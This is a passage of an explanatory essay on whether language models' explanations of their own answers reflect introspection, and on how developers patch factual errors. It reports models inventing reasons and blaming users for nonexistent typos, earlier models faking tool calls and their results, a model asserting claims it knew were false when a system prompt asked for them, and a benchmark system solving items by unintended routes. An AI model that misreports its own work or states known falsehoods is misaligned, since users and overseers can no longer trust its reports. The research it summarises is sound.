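An explanation can be accurate even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written about ice hockey tickets. After most sessions, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

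| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. The first two columns of figures come from sessions in which the models were told nothing about where the texts came from. The last column also includes two other versions of the task.

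DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most and performed worst. It also thanked the user at the start of 108 of its 114 explanations. It had more errors to explain than Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably raised its count, but GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. The amount of self-criticism therefore says little about how good a model's judgement is. (The study used only three texts, and Lee counted a word stem without checking what each explanation meant by it.)

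DeepSeek's explanation may well be correct, since the model attributed the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials. But anyone who saw the three texts, the model's guesses and the true ages could have suggested the same explanation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model correctly reported its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well, so the correct report does not show self-knowledge.

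Researchers therefore use the word *introspection* only when a model reports on its internal state by some means other than guessing from the visible text.

### Planting a "thought"

To test for introspection, a researcher has to know what the internal state contains. In Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a study from Anthropic, the solution was to put something there. Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state at one layer after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average state for other words. The difference, *v*, is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, asked whether it detected one, and changed the hidden state *h* at that layer while it answered:

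*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here α is the strength of the injection. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought, name the right concept, and detect the injection before writing anything that revealed the concept.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. To test whether an injection simply makes a model say yes to everything, Lindsey injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say yes more often.

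The result depends heavily on the question and on the model's training. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of the trials with an injection and in 20% of those without one, and only two of its 50 replies suggested introspection. Some versions of the models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also often reported injections that had not happened.

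When a reply is correct, the experiment confirms only that the model detected the injected concept and named it. Lindsey warns that other details, such as Opus 4.1's description of one concept as "overly intense", may be embellishments.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it said something. The model was asked to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial but injected the concept of bread into the model's state *before* the word appeared, and the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it.

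Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. The model therefore used a record of its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word. It had real but limited access to its own past processing, which did not extend to the reason, so the model invented one.

### Detecting an injection and guessing "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. The table gives the rate for each measure at its best layer, excluding incoherent replies.

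| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen and Llama misidentified an injected concept, they named common, concrete things, whatever the concept was. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. This suggests that the models did not perceive the concept even vaguely in these cases, because a vague perception should have led to guesses that resembled it.

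Qwen also named the concept correctly far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before its reply began. This suggests that the model often names the right concept only because the injection is still pushing it toward that word as it writes. Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone notices that something has happened and then invents what it was.

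Some of the models' positive answers came from a bias toward "yes". Under injection at one of the best settings, Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of detecting injections at the same setting, so the bias explains only part of that detection rate.

In another attempt to repeat Lindsey's experiment, an independent researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", into Llama 3.1 405B and recorded no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 controls. Weak injections had no visible effect, while strong ones reduced the reply to strings like "caps caps caps".

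The choice of layer may explain the failure, though the researcher concluded that the ability probably comes from something specific to Anthropic's models. The 400 trials used layer 84 of 126, a depth copied from the Claude experiments, and follow-up tests used layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with this model at layer 30. At layer 80, they found a correct naming rate of only 0.7%, which would give about three successes in 400 trials, and Lindsey's full criteria are stricter. The two results may therefore be compatible. A run at layer 30 with the stricter criteria would show whether the choice of layer caused the failure.

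### Is noticing the same as introspecting?

A model that detects an injection may only be noticing that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they left the model's internal state alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often labelled these trials as injections too. When given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

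Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They also argue that accuracy alone can't prove introspection. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its numbers exceed a limit would detect many injections without introspecting.

Looking inside the network is more informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. One group of components produces the answer "no" by default, and another group responds to the injection by suppressing the first, much as a familiar name suppresses Claude's default of declining to answer. The components that identify the injected concept are mostly different and are in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without knowing what it is.

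The detection ability comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 42% of control trials, where there was none, and about as often when there was one. Afterwards it raised no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8% of injections at the strength used for this comparison. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Training a model to refuse requests or deny having thoughts may therefore also stop it from reporting changes it has registered.

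*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked, the model normally denied any injection, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its layers. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it correctly reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model's denial that anything happened inside it is not reliable evidence either.

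### Apologising for someone else's word

In the injection experiments, researchers ask the model directly whether something is wrong. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice tampering when nobody asks. While a model answered a simple question, a program replaced every "the" in its output with another word, such as "scarf", and let the model continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 10,100 trials on each of 19 open models and had three judge models classify the replies.

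Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of the replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% mentioned that a word had been switched. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word.

When a model did comment on the word, it usually made up an innocent explanation. One Qwen model, whose answer to how many days there are in a week contained "Rowboat", apologised and claimed that it had meant to write "That's all!". Another blamed a typo in the user's question, which contained no typo. Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" with "I was trying to be playful". These explanations resemble those of the participants who explained a choice of photograph they hadn't made.

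The figure of 0.1% makes the models look worse than they are. A person who finds a strange word in their own writing also assumes a slip, because secret tampering is so unlikely. The program also altered the models' attempts to describe the problem. One reply reads "Lantern is replaced with lantern" because the program changed the word the model was trying to name, "the", to "lantern". In one sense, all 19 models did register the change, since their own next words were less predictable to them after a swap. The invented intentions are stronger evidence of confabulation than the lack of accusations. A model that writes "I meant to say" is describing a plan, but Cetoli's program inserted the word.

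In Lindsey's experiment, Claude usually said it hadn't intended the planted word "bread", but Lindsey had asked about the word and offered "an accident" as one of the answers. Cetoli didn't test any Claude models or ask such a question, so the two results don't conflict.

Models can also detect an error by reading what they have written, as they do in the seahorse loop. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama 3.3 70B by strengthening an unrelated concept inside it while it answered a question. In one trial, the model explained probability in terms of standing and sitting positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation. It corrected itself this way in 3.8% of trials. When the researchers instead put off-topic text at the start of its reply without steering it, the model corrected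 itself in 7–13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did with the same text. Detecting the error therefore seems to depend mostly on the text, and writing "I made a mistake" doesn't mean that the model has identified the cause.

### When a self-report can be accurate

Under some conditions, models do report correctly on something they could not have read in the conversation. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. The researchers gave each character random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The models saw only pairs of products and the correct choice, not the weights.

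In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights. They compared its statements with the weights implied by its own choices, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Early in training, Qwen3 32B already chose well, but the correlation was only about 0.25. Later in training it reached 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to describe its preferences. The weights were random, so the model could not have achieved this by guessing from common sense.

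By then, the learned preferences had moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe what it has learned only if the information is available early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words. They tested this on the smaller Qwen3 14B, which normally described its preferences badly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate.

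They then trained 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they described them. The components that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for describing in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Measuring this overlap might one day let developers judge whether to trust a self-report without knowing the right answer. For now it works on models specially trained in a narrow skill, and nobody has shown that it would flag an explanation like "I carried the one".

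### What a user can learn by asking "why?"

A model's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe what happened inside the network. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and finds that they do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also finds a benefit for both people and judge models, though its size depends on how the researchers constructed the related questions.

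This is consistent with the arithmetic case. Someone who falsely believes that Claude carries the one will still correctly predict that it can add other two-digit numbers. They would be wrong only about when and how it fails.

A user can therefore treat the explanation as a guess and test it. If a model claims that it took a writer for an adult because the text was formal, the user can rewrite the text informally and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still takes the writer for an adult, the formality probably wasn't the reason. The user can also ask about something the model got right, as the Gizmodo reporter did with Vermont. If the model explains the correct answer as a mistake, its explanations of real mistakes are also unreliable.

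Asking "why?" may also lead the model to check its work, which can correct an error even if the stated reason is invented. But an apology is not evidence that the new answer is better, as GPT-5's change from 21 states to 20 shows. Asking the model to list all 50 states and mark each "r" would be more useful, because the user can check the result without relying on the model's explanation.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably help either. In Lee's test, three of the six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the difference was slight.

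## How developers respond

Developers can change the system that produced a wrong answer, while users can only check the answer or ask again. Developers' fixes range from removing a single answer, which leaves the model unchanged, to changing the training so that the model declines to answer more often when it lacks the answer.

### Removing one answer

In May 2024, shortly after Google brought AI Overviews to all its US users, the feature answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" with material from a satirical article. The overview linked to a copy of the article on a geological software maker's website. Google wrote that practically nobody had searched for this question before the screenshots spread, and that hardly any web page discussed it seriously. Other overviews drew on sarcastic forum posts, and Google cited using glue to stick cheese to pizza as an example of the bad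 advice found on forums. By de Boer and colleagues' distinction, the model was misinformed here rather than confabulating.

Google stated that "we don't simply 'fix' queries one by one" and that it works on changes that help with many searches, including new ones. It said that, among more than a dozen such changes, AI Overviews would appear less often for nonsensical searches and for types of search where they had been unhelpful, and would draw less on satire and users' posts. But it also removes individual overviews that break its content policies. It found such violations in fewer than one in 7 million distinct searches that showed an overview. This figure counts harmful or obscene content, so it doesn't measure how often overviews are wrong.

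A year after the broad changes, AI Overviews were explaining invented sayings about badgers, which a detector for nonsensical searches should ideally have caught. The detector may have stopped many others, but we can't tell because Google published no rates from before and after. In January 2026, Google seems to have used the narrow repair after all, when the overview disappeared for one exact wording of the question about 2027.

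Switching off an overview works immediately, and users lose little because they still get ordinary search results. But the model is as likely as before to get a reworded question wrong.

### Adding an instruction

A developer can change the system prompt within minutes, without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. The February 2025 prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included the current date and an instruction to number each letter or word before giving a count. It also had an instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the user had changed one. The prompts for the Claude 4 models, three months later, no longer included the counting instruction, perhaps because training had made it unnecessary.

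Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic found a more serious error. The model often referred people with eating disorders to the helpline of the US National Eating Disorders Association, which had been out of service since 2023. The model's training text ran to May 2025, so it covered almost two years after the helpline closed. But older pages recommending the helpline probably outnumber reports of its closure, much as mentions of earlier years outnumber mentions of the latest one. Anthropic added an instruction to its chat site's prompt to recommend a different organisation.

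The instruction works only where that prompt is in use. Other companies build products on the same model with their own prompts, and Anthropic can only encourage them to add a similar line. Someone also has to notice if the replacement helpline closes. Instructions can interfere with one another. In Jo's car wash experiments, a scheme that had worked 100 times out of 100 worked in at most 6 of 20 runs when placed inside a longer prompt.

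There is little published evidence of how well such patches work. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.6 recommended the closed helpline before or after the change. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's own products include a standard prompt designed to prevent some kinds of deception, such as false reports of completed work. OpenAI ran its deception tests without that prompt, which is a sensible way to test the model itself but leaves the prompt's effect unknown.

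### Sending the question to a reasoning model

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT combined a fast model and a slower reasoning model under one name. A program called a router chose between them for each message, based on the type of conversation, how difficult the request seemed, whether the request needed a tool, and phrases such as "think hard about this".

The weakness of this design is that the router has to estimate a question's difficulty before either model has worked on it. Counting the b's in "blueberry" looks easy, so the router is likely to choose the fast model, which gets it wrong. The router also broke down for part of the release day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Healy's conversation about "blueberry" was that day. The breakdown can't fully explain the error, though, because minimaxir got the same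 wrong answer by calling the fast model directly.

Reasoning takes time and costs money. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a 30-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent, and adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 8 cents more. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped routing messages automatically for free users and had made the fast model their default.

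Reasoning mode helps with questions that need a few steps, such as counting letters or checking a list of senators. It is less reliable when the model has to recall a fact. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on obscure questions without web search and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain. Turning on reasoning mode raised the net score (correct minus incorrect answers). But a further setting that encouraged the model to put more effort into each question increased both correct and incorrect answers, and the net score fell.

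Uncertain answers must have become rarer, because the three shares add up to 100%. Suppose the model starts with 50% correct, 20% incorrect and 30% uncertain, and more effort changes this to 53%, 25% and 22%. These figures are invented, since Anthropic shows the results only in charts. The uncertain share falls by eight points, while the correct share rises by three and the incorrect share by five, so the net score drops from 30 to 28. Anthropic doesn't publish the changes question by question, so some correct answers may also have become wrong. Overall, with extra effort, the model replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer more often than with a right one.

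The same thing happened, to a smaller degree, on questions in 12 languages based on Wikipedia articles that each exist in only one of those languages. A plausible reason is that longer reasoning produces more candidate answers, and more arguments for each, without adding any information, and an argument for a wrong date can still be fluent.

### Connecting a tool

A search engine or calculator gives a model more information. The models that Haas and colleagues tested answered almost all SimpleQA Verified questions correctly once they had search. But if a tool fails or is missing, the model has to tell the user so.

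In April 2026, Anthropic tested for confabulation with two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked the model to do things like run code or read a file when it had no tool for doing so. The other referred to something missing, such as an attachment or an earlier conversation that never happened. Previous Claude models often wrote a fake tool call followed by a fake result. This is the same kind of confabulation as describing a picture that nobody sent, but it may be harder to spot because the invented result looks like real computer output.

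Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of such inventions in both sets. It typically replied that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. But its lead over Opus 4.6 is exaggerated because Anthropic had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to fail.

OpenAI ran a similar test in which the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was about ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention the problem. The underlying rates appear only in a chart.

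### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained open models with reinforcement learning, using scoring similar to the rules that Kalai and colleagues proposed but did not use to train a model. They gave different rewards for a correct answer, an admission of not knowing, and a false answer. This cut false answers by more than a quarter compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The result is better evidence than a comparison of finished products, which differ in many ways besides how their developers rewarded them.

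Commercial developers reveal less. Anthropic calls reducing hallucinations "a core training objective" and judges its models by net score, but it doesn't publish the rewards it uses in training. Outsiders can see only that some recent models decline to answer far more often than older ones.

A model trained this way sometimes declines to answer even when its guess would have been right. The method also depends on the model having some internal sign that it doesn't know the answer, so it would probably not help with the five-legged dog, which models confidently got wrong.

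### Solved or memorised

A model that now answers a famous question correctly may have gained the ability it lacked, or may have only learned that one answer. Repeating the question can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model would answer correctly every time in either case. The usual test is to write new variants that require the same ability, ask the original and the variants many times, and compare the model's accuracy on each.

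A gap between the two could also arise because the variants are harder. Including an older model, trained before the question became famous, helps check for this. The invented figures below illustrate possible results.

| Model | Original question | Fresh variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the question spread | 20% | 25% | −5 points |
| Later model that memorised the answer | 100% | 30% | 70 points |
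| Later model that gained the ability | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

Some variants should also have the opposite answer, as in Li and colleagues' pairs.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics that developers had used for years. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little difference. Models more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger gaps between their old and new scores, which is evidence that memorisation caused part of the gaps.

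The evidence on the viral questions is thinner. By April 2026, ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry" but not those in "cranberry". That looks like a large gap, but the evidence for it comes from users' scattered attempts. Li and colleagues' new scenarios are a much better test of the ability behind the car wash question, but the researchers did not run the original question alongside them, so their results don't measure a gap. Nobody seems to have published results on plausible but nonexistent emojis other than the seahorse.

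A model can do better on original test questions than on altered ones without having memorised the answers. The models that Vo and colleagues tested had probably never seen the questions about ordinary pictures, but they did far better on these than on questions about altered pictures because they had learned that dogs have four legs.

### What publicity adds to the web

Public discussion of a failure becomes training text for later models. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Mythos 5.1, nine months after the seahorse emoji craze and four months after the car wash question. Articles about the seahorse emoji give a later model the fact it needs, that the emoji doesn't exist. But a model can learn from articles about the car wash question that one should drive there without becoming any better at noticing that having new tyres fitted also requires taking the car.

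Articles about a model's failure quote its wrong answer. Nothing in pretraining marks the quoted answer as false, so the model has to infer this from the surrounding text. It usually can, because the headline tends to make clear that the answer is wrong.

Search results can cause a more direct problem, because an answer may depend on a single page. The Verge reported in June 2024 that AI Overviews was again recommending glue for pizza, this time citing an article by a Business Insider journalist who had baked and eaten such a pizza because of the original error. Few pages had discussed the subject before the scandal, and coverage of the scandal added more.

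Publicity can spoil benchmarks in the same way, when their answers appear on pages that a model can find. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In the version with several cooperating agents, better checks had flagged 11 problems that the system solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The system still answered 5 of the 11 correctly, and its overall score fell only from 82.62% to 82.07%.

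### How system cards score honesty

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported factual errors in the system cards for their new models, but they measured different things.

| Model and date | Questions | How the company scores them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Three sets of obscure questions, without search | Correct minus incorrect; "uncertain" counts as zero | Best net score among the Claude models compared |
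| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The same three sets | The same | Better than Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Public part of AA-Omniscience | The same | 57, slightly below Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | Share of replies with any error, and share repeating the flagged error | Fewer of both than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The three sets are SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and the internal 100Q-Hard. The difference between Mythos 5 and 5.1 is within the margin of error, so Anthropic's trend is upward through the spring and flat afterward. In Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.1 answered more readily, which had the same mixed effect as extra effort in Opus 4.6.

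The score also depends heavily on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis's figures for Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, imply a net score of only 43, compared with 57. The private questions can't explain much of the gap, because across models they are about as hard as the public ones. Part of it may arise because Fable's stricter safeguards pass some requests to weaker models, and the two testers may also have used different settings.

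OpenAI's test is closer to real use, since the conversations come from ChatGPT users. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors and don't show how often the model errs in general. If OpenAI had merely corrected the errors that users reported, the second of the two measures would have fallen sharply and the first much less, because replies would still contain other mistakes. OpenAI reports substantial improvement on both, especially at the settings with the least reasoning, which suggests that the model itself improved.

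The comparison is still biased towards the new model because it uses conversations in which earlier models failed. A new model that was equally unreliable but made different mistakes would look better on them. OpenAI also doesn't report separately how often the model declines to answer, so readers can't tell whether it improved by getting more answers right or by answering more cautiously.

When Google published results for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, it reported only accuracy, a type of score that rewards guessing.

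Anthropic also tests models with questions that have a false premise, such as an invented theory. One question asks directly whether the theory exists, and another assumes it does, such as by asking how people typically apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it rejects the premise in the first question but goes along with it in the second. A model that wrongly believes there is a seahorse emoji and says so both times would not count as dishonest. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both passed more than 96% of the time, so it made the test harder for the next model.

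Another test, MASK, checks whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did worse on it than the other models released since Mythos Preview. The model more readily wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt called for such claims, even though its reasoning identified them as false. It had judged the request "low-harm". An instruction about a helpline works better on a model that follows its system prompt closely, but developers can also make such a model assert claims it has just identified as false.

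### Whether one silly question deserves a repair

Developers have good reason not to write a special fix for a question like the one about the seahorse emoji. Almost nobody needs the answer, and a wrong one does no harm. A fix takes time, may add another line to a crowded system prompt, and makes the question useless as a test. If a later model answers the question and unpublished variants of it correctly without a special fix, the developer has evidence that the model has improved more generally.

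The opposing argument is that these simple questions are an easy way to detect faults that also affect answers to serious ones. The football loop starts when a model answers "yes" before checking, and the same habit led GPT-4 to invent details of real senators' education. A model that gets the year wrong may reject genuine news as fake. A model that recommends a closed helpline is repeating what was true in most of its training text, as is one that gives last year's date.

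Correcting an answer and investigating its cause are separate decisions, so these arguments conflict less than they seem to. The urgency of a correction depends on the harm the error could do. Someone in a crisis may call the closed helpline, so Anthropic was right to patch that answer without waiting for a better model, but the seahorse error can wait for one. An investigation is worthwhile if the model also fails on similar questions. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have asked the model about 50 other organisations that had closed or changed their number. If it had recommended many of the closed organisations or given many old numbers, the instruction about one helpline would have fixed only the case that testers happened to notice.
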